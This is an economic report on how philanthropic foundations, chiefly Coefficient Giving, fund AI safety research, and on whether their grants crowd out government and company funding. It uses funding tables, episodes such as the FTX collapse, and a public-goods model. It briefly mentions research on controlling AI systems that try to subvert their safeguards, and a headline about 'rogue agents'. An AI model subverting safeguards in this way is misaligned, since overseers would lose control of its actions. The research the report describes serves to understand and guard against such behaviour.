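# Philanthropic foundations as the main funders of AI safety research, and their effect on government and company funding

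## AI safety research as a shared good, and who might pay for it

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on alignment, which means getting such systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. For roughly the field's first decade, most of the money from outside the AI companies came from a few private donors, above all Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Governments and AI companies also had reasons to pay for this research, and eventually they paid for some of it. It is an open question whether the donors' money discouraged them from funding it, encouraged them or had no effect. The answer depends partly on what kind of economic good the research is and partly on what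 each potential funder stood to gain from it.

### What the research produces

A typical product of this research is a test such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Percy Liang of Stanford University created it with support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which describes the grantmaker's own successes, lists Cybench as a standard part of the checks on leading models before release. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have also adopted it.

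Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a system from human judgments that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. People look at two samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to score well with that predictor. Companies have refined the method since, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for AI developers, RLHF and its descendants remain central to the most advanced systems.

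Definitions of AI safety research differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and leaves out policy research. Its agenda, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes assessing risks, building reliable systems, controlling those systems in use and preparing society for failures. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online survey of grants last updated in January 2025, covers research on the risks of advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's survival, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

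These choices can affect a count of who paid more than anything else does. The same survey's estimate of what universities contribute ranges from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on which academics are counted. Philanthropic totals are also imprecise, because they can combine different kinds of work. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026, a single sum that covers technical research, security and training new people.

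### Which parts are public goods

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one party's use does not leave less for others. A stable climate has both properties. An ocean fishery is open to everyone, but every catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network can serve an extra user without reducing the service others get, but its owner can exclude anyone who does not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses this classification and finds that AI safety falls into more than one category.

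Published tests fit the definition of a shared good well, since one laboratory's use of Cybench takes nothing away from another's. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an economic analysis of AI testing, draws the usual conclusion that private builders produce too few good tests because they capture only a fraction of the value, while regulators, business customers and the public get the rest. The expense also recurs, because models outgrow old tests and somebody has to pay for harder ones just as accurate measurement becomes more important.

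Besides knowledge, safety research produces a second good, a lower chance of disaster. If a developer stops its model from helping someone make a dangerous virus, people who have never bought anything from that developer are safer. The developer may keep its technique secret, but it can't sell the lower risk to its customers alone. Blomquist and colleagues draw much the same distinction, noting that safety remains a public good even when the tools for it are private.

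This makes free-riding possible, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Whoever undertakes a safety project bears its cost, while the benefit spreads to competitors, other countries and everybody else. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, the parties invest too little even when they all recognise that they would collectively gain from investing more.

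Much safety work is nevertheless partly private. A researcher or computer chip at work on one project is unavailable for another, and companies can withhold their findings. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary because AI researchers have traditionally published early and openly, but that tradition formed before the commercial stakes were large, so it is weak evidence of what will happen now. They see the overlap between safety and capability as a more lasting obstacle. Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more powerful, and a company or country in a race will hesitate to share those. Casper and colleagues look for work that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage, and suggest methods of evaluating risk, standards for managing it, and some means of verification. Their precedent is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate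 on aviation safety.

Other safety research mainly improves a company's product. A chatbot that invents facts annoys customers and keeps banks from relying on it, so a company that fixed the problem would win business. Companies fund this research to compete, without help from donors. RLHF is partly a shared good, because its inventors published it and anyone can use it. But it also helps make a chatbot pleasant and useful, which gave companies a strong reason to spend money refining it.

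*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies have a commercial reason to prevent frequent failures, which drive away customers, but that rare catastrophes are too uncertain for preventing them to bring a dependable commercial advantage. Its evidence includes a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on everyday failings such as biased decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". This is consistent with catastrophic risks being especially neglected, but it is weak evidence because opinions about priorities do not measure what companies spend.

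### Foundations, governments and companies

Foundations, governments and AI companies might each pay for AI safety research. Foundations here include individual donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments can pay through research councils or their own safety institutes. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety teams and sometimes make grants to outsiders. These categories overlap. For example, Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*), so a company's success may end up funding a foundation.

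What separates these payers is their valuation of the research, meaning how much each would give up for more of it. Valuation depends on an actor's stakes and on its beliefs about the risk. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, worked out a version for society as a whole. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, escaping a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. How much to spend also depends on how far the money reduces the risk, and Jones's model puts the pieces together as a product:

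s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, as a multiple of one year's consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%. So a society that cared only about people now alive might still spend nearly 2% of its income on the problem. Counting future generations raises the value-of-life term. Two actors with the same stakes can arrive at very different shares just because one thinks the risk is smaller.

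*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a larger figure. It calculates that an imaginary planner who looks after everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimates, which are the lowest among experts. But that figure assumes the risk is eliminated entirely, which research funding cannot guarantee. Jones found that spending nothing can be right where the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

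Given the number of lives at stake, governments should be eager to fund AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They say democracies should not be guided by a more sweeping argument based on the interests of all future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A foundation is free to accept that argument. It can also count benefits to people in every country, whereas a national government that puts its own citizens first counts only part of the worldwide benefit.

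Beliefs also affect who pays for AI safety research, but in a less obvious way, because a funder can support it without thinking catastrophe is likely. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make the subject a priority. He expected AI to do good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. But he thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. That chance was enough for Open Philanthropy because it multiplies probabilities by stakes and accepts that many of its grants will fail.

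Karnofsky also thought philanthropy was well suited to long-term investments with a low chance of success, such as supporting a field for years before anyone needs its results. Elected governments find this harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that cooperation on safety takes years or decades, while political cycles are much shorter. It gives the example of a 2023 American order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. The order lapsed when the administration changed. However, patience may distinguish foundations less than it used to. By 2026, Coefficient Giving was justifying its faster spending on the grounds that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, and ministers and chief executives plan that far ahead too.

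Each funder also answers to different people. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, that in the early years the grantmaker's team focused on being able to give away her and Moskovitz's money. Two willing donors could launch a programme that a legislature might have debated for years. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that the interested government funders seemed to work under heavy constraints. But the donors' freedom also means that their tastes shape the field. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that some conservative policy groups might do useful work and still be a poor fit for Good Ventures. It has also acknowledged that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worth funding.

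Companies answer to shareholders, and they bear the whole cost of a safety measure but only part of the harm it prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the incentive to invest weakens when harm is delayed, scattered or hard to trace to its source, and that a firm which spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally drives those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because its customers do not pay it for the full value of its safety work. Tsoy had toxic output, misuse and misinformation in mind, but the shortfall should be at least as large for catastrophes, because most of the potential victims are not customers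 of the companies involved.

If AI companies spend too little on safety research, disbelief in the risks is a poor explanation. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to balancing shareholders' interests against the public good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come if that public benefit became costly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company as willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanting other measures to apply across the whole industry. A company in that position values safety and would contribute more if it were sure its rivals would too.

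### Deterring, seeding or neither

A donor who wants to add to what others spend has to guess what those others would have funded anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) attempts this for companies, using their incentives to predict which topics they are likely to study and which may need support from governments or philanthropists. Funders of other shared goods, such as lighthouses, have long faced the same difficulty.

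Crowding out is a fall in one actor's contribution caused by another's. Suppose the owner of a port's largest fleet pays £1,000 a year for a light on some dangerous rocks. Every passing ship benefits, and the town council pays nothing. In the counterfactual, where the shipowner doesn't provide a light, the council spends £400 a year on a smaller one. The shipowner's money has therefore crowded out £400 of the council's, and total spending on lights has risen by only £600. Crowding out can be partial, as here, or complete.

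In a second version of the story, the council would spend nothing on an unlit coast, but it buys a foghorn once ships begin to arrive at night. This is crowding in, a rise in one actor's contribution caused by another's. The shipowner's £1,000 was seed money, an early contribution that makes later ones by others worthwhile. In a third version, the council has no interest in shipping and would pay nothing with or without the light.

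The effect of philanthropy on other funding for AI safety research depends on what governments and companies would have paid without it. Philanthropic money may have discouraged them from paying, encouraged them to contribute later, or done neither.

- **It deterred them:** governments and companies would have paid more, or sooner, if the foundations had not already been paying.
- **It seeded their contributions:** the foundations paid for the early tests, results and trained people that later made it worthwhile for governments and companies to spend money of their own.
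- **It did neither:** governments and companies followed their own politics, fears and commercial interests, and would have paid about the same in any case.

Foundation funding may affect governments and companies differently, and its effect in 2026 may differ from its effect in 2016. The government's lack of spending in the early years has three possible explanations. Officials may have held back because a foundation was already funding the work. They may have been preparing to act on foundation-funded research that had not yet matured. Or they may never have considered the subject. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of what other funders would have done without the foundation's money, such as the reasons officials gave at the time or how other funders responded when a large donor suddenly withdrew.

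## How concentrated the funding was, and what happened when it changed

Research on the dangers of advanced AI started with very little money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to two small organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but its staff came to see such AI as a threat and turned to studying the risks in 2005. Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2003. A small group of private donors kept this work going. Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, also became DeepMind's first investor after meeting its founders through Yudkowsky.

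### The first decade

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Even two years later, the whole AI safety field was spending only about $9 million a year, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy took up the subject in 2015, when it had little company among donors. Its grants soon made up most of the field's known funding. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find how to do the most good with a given sum, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million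 and $50 million, a wide range that suggests the total was poorly known.

The second-largest fund over this period was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started making grants in 2019 with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF brings in people who know the field for a month or two to investigate applicants and recommend grants, rather than keeping a large permanent staff as Open Philanthropy does. Tallinn's priorities include restricting AI, such as through off-switches and speed limits on its development. By the end of 2024 SFF had given about $53 million to AI safety projects, $30 million of it in 2023. Its median AI safety grant was $100,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

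The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, with a median of $25,000, often to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research. But about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so the field's funding was less diverse than it appeared.

The survey puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants at about $336 million, including $46 million in 2023. That total was 12% of its giving to all causes. Adding the survey's totals for SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the short-lived FTX Future Fund brings the sum to about $430 million, of which Open Philanthropy provided 78%.

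These figures come from adding up grants in the funders' public databases. Large grants often cover several years but are counted all at once, as when Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in 2021. A rise or fall from one year to the next may therefore not reflect a real change in funding. The main chart also omits most small funds, university grants, individual gifts and company spending.

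The biggest omission is a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. It was nearly twice everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety, and counting it would cut Open Philanthropy's share of the total from 78% to about 31%. Leaving it out of a measure of research funding is reasonable, because money in a nonprofit's account has not yet paid for any research. Still, the Future of Life Institute was the field's richest institution, even though Open Philanthropy spent the most.

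### Shares in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 there were more funders, and the sums were much larger. The table combines what the main funders have published about their giving with estimates where they have published little. The 2026 figures are expectations as of mid-2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
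| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| Six smaller funds | $29M | 5% | $63M | 4% |
| Total | $554M | | $1,793M | |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Economists often measure concentration by the number of equal-sized players that would produce the same level of concentration. They calculate it by squaring each player's share, adding the squares, and dividing one by the total. By that measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and should have 2.7 in 2026.

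The 2026 figures are uncertain because Longview's is double its total for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on the $130 million in grants it had announced. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share would be about 65%. The table uses the same rough annual figure in both years for two of the small funds, which hardly affects the shares. The table also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another. For example, BlueDot Impact receives money from Coefficient Giving and makes small grants.

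The figures mix research with other work. The $400 million for 2025 comes from public grants in two of Coefficient Giving's programmes, including grants for policy and training. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical research alone, spread across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving also reports $351 million in 2025 for technical research, security and building the field. Using the $351 million figure in the table would lower Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 only slightly, to about 70%.

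Coefficient Giving also advises philanthropists other than Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. These other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that it directed across all causes in 2025. Its public database generally leaves out other donors' money (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), so the $400 million is probably close to what Tuna and Moskovitz gave through Good Ventures, and lower than what Coefficient Giving influenced.

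Critics of the field have also noticed how concentrated its funding is. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and pointed to Moskovitz's organisation in particular. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used this research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Supporters and opponents of the funding both accept that most of it comes from very few people, but dispute whether this is a public service or undue influence.

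### What belongs in the total

All these shares exclude government and company funding. Including it changes the 2023 figures considerably. The survey's estimates for the main funds and smaller individual donors add up to about $82 million in philanthropy that year, of which Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, or 56%.

The same survey estimated that four AI companies spent $32 million on safety. This figure is the probable size of their safety teams multiplied by roughly twice a typical salary. The survey put academic research at $11 million, mostly because of a new programme at the US National Science Foundation. Companies also announced $20 million in research grants to outsiders, and the British government announced £100 million, or about $127 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI.

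| What the 2023 total includes | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $82M | 56% |
| Plus company safety teams and academic research | $125M | 37% |
| Plus companies' grants to outsiders | $145M | 32% |
| Plus the British taskforce | $272M | 17% |

The last row overstates the government's share, because the £100 million was an announced sum rather than one year's spending, and it covered regulation and international coordination as well as research. But even in the second row, the funder that had provided most of the money accounts for little more than a third of the total.

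The 2025 result is just as sensitive. Other philanthropists gave about $154 million that year, so $246 million from companies would have brought Coefficient Giving's share of the combined total down to half. At the $600,000 per employee that the survey assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, that would pay for about 410 safety staff across the industry.

Both ways of counting are useful. The philanthropic total is the right one for a small nonprofit that has no prospect of a government contract and needs to know who gives grants. But it does not show whether donors displaced other funders, because a donor could provide 90% of all philanthropy in a field whether governments were spending ten times as much or nothing at all.

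Sudden changes in funding are more useful for working out who would have paid otherwise than even a complete total, which would only show who paid. If a large donor was deterring other funders, they should spend more when it leaves and less when it expands. If it was encouraging them, their spending should move in the same direction as the donor's, probably after a delay. If governments and companies were ignoring the donor, their spending should follow something else, such as news about AI. There have been three large changes since 2022, though none is a clean experiment.

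### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with wealth from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had awarded about $32 million for AI safety, a faster rate of giving than Open Philanthropy's in 2023. Its grants included $5 million to the nonprofit Ought, for an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for theoretical work on alignment.

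FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Besides losing future funding, recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. Even the $32 million may be too high, since some of the promised grants may never have been paid.

Other donors filled part of the gap. SFF gave about $18 million to all its causes in 2022 and expected to give between $30 million and $42 million in 2023. Several new grantmakers also opened in 2023 with between $8.5 million and $9.7 million to distribute, but about $5 million of this was from Lightspeed Grants, which relied mainly on Tallinn. If Lightspeed is excluded to avoid counting Tallinn's money twice, even the highest estimates would add less than $30 million a year. The Future Fund had awarded more than that in about six months. Lightspeed received some 600 applications, and grantmakers began to complain of too little money after years of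 complaining that there were too few good projects.

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, was the obvious candidate to take over, and it had the money. But in September 2023 only one member of its staff, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical safety grants, so the number of proposals she could read limited how fast it could respond.

Governments and companies started funding this research soon afterwards. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023. That October, several AI companies launched a $10 million fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in December OpenAI offered $10 million of its own. Judging by the dates alone, it looks as if a donor had been deterring other funders and then stopped.

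ChatGPT's release is a much better explanation for the government funding that followed than the collapse of FTX's Future Fund. OpenAI released it less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and millions of people, including ministers, were soon using a capable AI system. The Future Fund had lasted only nine months, less than a normal government budget cycle, so officials are unlikely to have cut their plans because of the fund in the spring and restored them because of its collapse in the winter. Open Philanthropy was also still operating, so officials who had been relying on philanthropy could have continued to do so.

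The collapse is more informative about donors. Those who already cared about the subject gave more, as one would expect if each had been taking the others' giving into account. But they replaced only part of the lost funding, and it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was a response to that loss and how much was a response to ChatGPT.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including some right-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, and the rationalist community, a subculture devoted to clearer reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. It still provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. The change came from one donor's preferences and did not coincide with a bankruptcy or a new AI system, so in that respect it is a better test of what happens when funding changes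 than the collapse of FTX.

Another philanthropist again responded by giving more. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in its 2024 round and gave more than $19 million, but this was not enough to close the gaps. One of the round's grant recommenders guessed that organisations in the abandoned areas had access to only about a quarter of all philanthropic money, and estimated that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in the San Francisco Bay Area, faced a serious shortfall. Non-trivial, a programme for high-school students, was $1 million short.

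Governments and companies had little reason to step in. A ministry was unlikely to finance a rationalist website, and an AI company would hesitate to back a think tank that might campaign for tighter rules. Their absence is therefore weak evidence about whether they would fund technical research, which they do have reasons to want and which Good Ventures kept funding. The organisations that suffered most had no other funder to approach. The episode shows how much a grantee's prospects depended on the tastes of two people, and how far Tallinn served as the alternative.

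In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, announced Lightcone Commons, a fund that uses SFF's method of choosing grants and expects to give $20 million in its first year. Its backers include Tallinn and, despite the events of 2024, Moskovitz.

The technical laboratory FAR.AI was probably underfunded in 2024 too, but the cause was Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring people to assess technical work. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the laboratory won more than $30 million in commitments the following year from backers including Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research. A staff shortage at the main donor could be solved with time, which made it easier to overcome than the loss of a donor's sympathy.

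### The slow start and the expansion of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's slowness in funding technical research matters as much as any of its cuts. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety projects in 2024, which a later count revised to $46 million. Coincidentally, the survey also gives $46 million as the total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023.

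Berger admitted that this rate of spending had been too slow and said the organisation was now catching up. It had struggled to hire senior people and had failed to find an experienced outsider to lead its technical programme. Its leaders had also been disappointed with the results of their earlier technical grants. They then took too long to notice that the research was becoming more productive because better AI models let scientists test predicted dangers on real systems.

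During this delay, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) left worthwhile research unfunded for a year or two, by its own later judgment, so the dominant funder's presence in the field did not guarantee that good projects had money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did make grants in the area, and Coefficient Giving has said it was glad that someone was doing so independently before its own expansion. But the smaller fund had raised only about $30 million over three years. A large donor that moves slowly may be worse for a field than no donor at all if outsiders assume that the work is already funded, though there is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way about technical safety.

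Spending then rose quickly, with technical grants more than tripling in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed a combined $168 million to technical research, security and field-building in 2024, about twice that in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It made its largest ever AI safety grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

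These are commitments, so they overstate what researchers will spend in a single year. Resolution describes its $160 million as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Although the field as a whole has become less concentrated, Resolution, one of its largest new organisations, will begin with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. It hopes to attract others after it has shown some success.

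Coefficient Giving's growth does not appear to have driven other donors away. Other philanthropic funding is on course to rise fivefold, from about $154 million in 2025 to $793 million in 2026, while Coefficient Giving's own contribution grows two and a half times. Among the larger funds, only SFF is expected to give less, and the decline is small and well within the error of the estimates. There is no sign that governments are cutting their funding either. In Britain, for example, UK AISI reports that a programme of alignment grants that began in July 2025 with just over £15 million has grown to £27 million with the help of new partners.

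This counts against complete crowding out. It doesn't rule out partial crowding out, because other funders' giving might have grown even faster without Coefficient Giving. It also isn't good evidence of crowding in. AI systems were improving rapidly throughout the period, which gave every funder a reason to spend more, and some donors were becoming much richer as the value of AI companies rose. Both would have raised other funders' giving even if Coefficient Giving had done nothing.

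The expansion also showed that money was no longer the main constraint. Writing on behalf of Coefficient Giving's AI teams in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) said that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers the money would sit in an account. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for SFF, found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. lukeprog replied that an organisation might have a funding gap because it was looking for other donors, because extra money would achieve too little, or because nobody had yet had time to review its request.

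That exchange makes funding gaps harder to use as evidence. An organisation may lack money because every funder overlooked it, or because it is waiting in a queue at a foundation with a billion dollars to give. In the second case, a government that funds the project frees some of Coefficient Giving's staff time but doesn't change its budget.

The next sudden change in funding may come from the stock market, because much of the new philanthropy is expected to come from shares in AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, for instance, reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if these companies' valuations fall, the budget for independent scrutiny of them will shrink. A crash would show how many organisations could survive on Good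 Ventures' older fortune from Facebook. It would be a poor test of whether philanthropy deters companies from paying for safety research, because their safety budgets would probably be falling at the same time.

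## Why the actor who cares most may end up paying for everything

Records of who paid for AI safety research cannot show what governments and companies would have spent without the foundations. Economists have a standard model for this kind of question, in which several parties value a shared good to different degrees and nobody can make them pay for it, and in its simplest form one party pays for everything.

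### The voluntary contribution model

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, imagined a group of people who each divide an income between private purchases and gifts to a public good. Each person cares about the total supply of the good, not who paid for it, and chooses a gift while taking everyone else's as given. The group is in equilibrium when nobody wants to change their gift after seeing the others'. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that under very weak assumptions exactly one such equilibrium exists, so the model predicts a single outcome.

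A version simple enough to solve by hand gives each actor this payoff:

v ln G − g

Here *G* is everyone's total spending on the research, *g* is the actor's own gift, and *v* measures how much the actor values the research. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, each doubling of *G* is worth the same to the actor, about 0.69*v*, so the first few million dollars matter far more than the last few.

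One extra dollar of research is worth *v*/*G* dollars to the actor. Giving is therefore worthwhile while *G* is below *v*, and stops being worthwhile when *G* reaches *v*. If nobody else gave anything, the actor would spend exactly *v*, so *v* is also its stand-alone amount, meaning what it would spend on the good by itself. If others are already giving, the actor only makes up the difference:

own gift = v − others' gifts (or zero, if the others already give v or more)

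Suppose a foundation has a stand-alone amount of $100 million a year, a government has one of $60 million and a company has one of $30 million. If the government starts by paying its $60 million, the foundation adds $40 million to reach the total it wants. But at a total of $100 million, the last dollar the government spends is worth only 60 cents to it, so it cuts back. The foundation makes up the difference, and this repeats until the foundation pays the full $100 million and the government pays nothing. The company never pays, because at that total an extra dollar of research is worth only 30 cents to it. The foundation is the high-valuation supplier, meaning the actor with the largest stand-alone amount, and the other two free-ride.

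The result is too little research. When the total is $100 million, one more dollar is worth $1.00 to the foundation, $0.60 to the government and $0.30 to the company, so the three of them together would get $1.90 of benefit for each dollar spent. The efficient total is the one at which their combined benefit from an extra dollar has fallen to a dollar:

(100 + 60 + 30) / G = 1, so G = 190

The three funders could reach $190 million if each paid its own stand-alone amount. But the government would refuse, because it would pay $60 million for extra research worth about $39 million to it. The company would also lose, paying $30 million for research worth about $19 million to it. The foundation would gain about $64 million, twice what it would need to compensate the other two. A deal could therefore benefit all three, but none of them can bring it about just by changing its own gift.

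The economist Mancur Olson calls this outcome the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics (Olson, 2008). The party with the strongest demand buys as much as it wants for itself, and the others automatically receive the same amount, so they have no reason to buy more. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to NATO and the United Nations and concluded that alliances spend too little on their common purposes and that the larger members pay more than their proportional share.

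In AI safety, a foundation is the "great" party in Olson's sense because it values the research highly, not because it is the richest. The American government has far more money than Good Ventures and many more lives to protect. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) compares science funded by taxes with science funded by private foundations, and notes that under private funding the people who want the research most pay more, but their preferences also count for more. The exploited foundation therefore gets something in return, because other parties that leave it to pay for the research also let it choose the projects.

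### How much the foundation's money adds

In the example, the foundation pays for all $100 million of research but raises the total by only $40 million. Without the foundation, the government would pay $60 million, so the foundation's money crowds out that much government funding.

If the government's stand-alone amount drops to $5 million and the company's to $3 million, the foundation still pays $100 million and the others still pay nothing. Without the foundation, the government would spend just $5 million, so this time the foundation's money adds $95 million to total spending.

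| Millions of dollars a year | Others care a good deal | Others barely care |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone amounts (foundation, government, company) | 100, 60, 30 | 100, 5, 3 |
| What each is seen to give | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Total without the foundation | 60 | 5 |
| What the foundation adds | 40 | 95 |
| Efficient total | 190 | 108 |

High concentration of funding is poor evidence of crowding out, because each funder's accounts would be the same in all of these cases. The amount crowded out depends on what the other actors would have spent alone, which the accounts don't show. In this version of the model, the amount crowded out equals the second-largest stand-alone amount.

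The company free-rides on the foundation, but the foundation has not crowded out any of its money, because if the foundation left, the government would take over and the company would still pay nothing. Only if the foundation and the government both left would it become clear whether the company would ever pay. A company that does not start funding research when a donor withdraws may therefore still have an interest in it, but expect someone else to step in.

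In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the same model to study computer security, but lets the cost of effort differ between actors. The actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even when another could do it more cheaply. Suppose the company has its own advanced models and can do for 50 cents what costs the foundation's grantees a dollar. If it were the only funder, the company would then want $60 million worth of research, measured at the foundation's prices. The foundation wants $100 million worth, so it still funds everything, and pays $100 million for work that the company could have done for $50 million.

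### If the foundation could refuse to pay

So far each actor has chosen its gift without being able to influence the others. But a foundation might reason that if it refused to pay, the government would have to. Varian analysed a version of the game in which one actor first makes an irreversible decision, and the other sees it before choosing.

Suppose the foundation moves first. A small gift is useless to it: if it gives $20 million, a government that wants a total of $60 million just gives $40 million instead of $60 million. So the foundation has only two sensible choices. It can pay its full $100 million, or it can pay nothing and accept whatever the government buys. If the government's stand-alone amount is *x*, paying nothing is better when

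100 ln x > 100 ln 100 − 100

which simplifies to *x* > 100/*e*, or about 37, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.72). A government with a stand-alone amount of $60 million is above that threshold. By refusing to pay, the foundation would save $100 million and lose research worth about $51 million to it. Total spending would fall from $100 million to $60 million. A government that would spend only $5 million is well below the threshold, and the foundation would do better to pay for the research itself.

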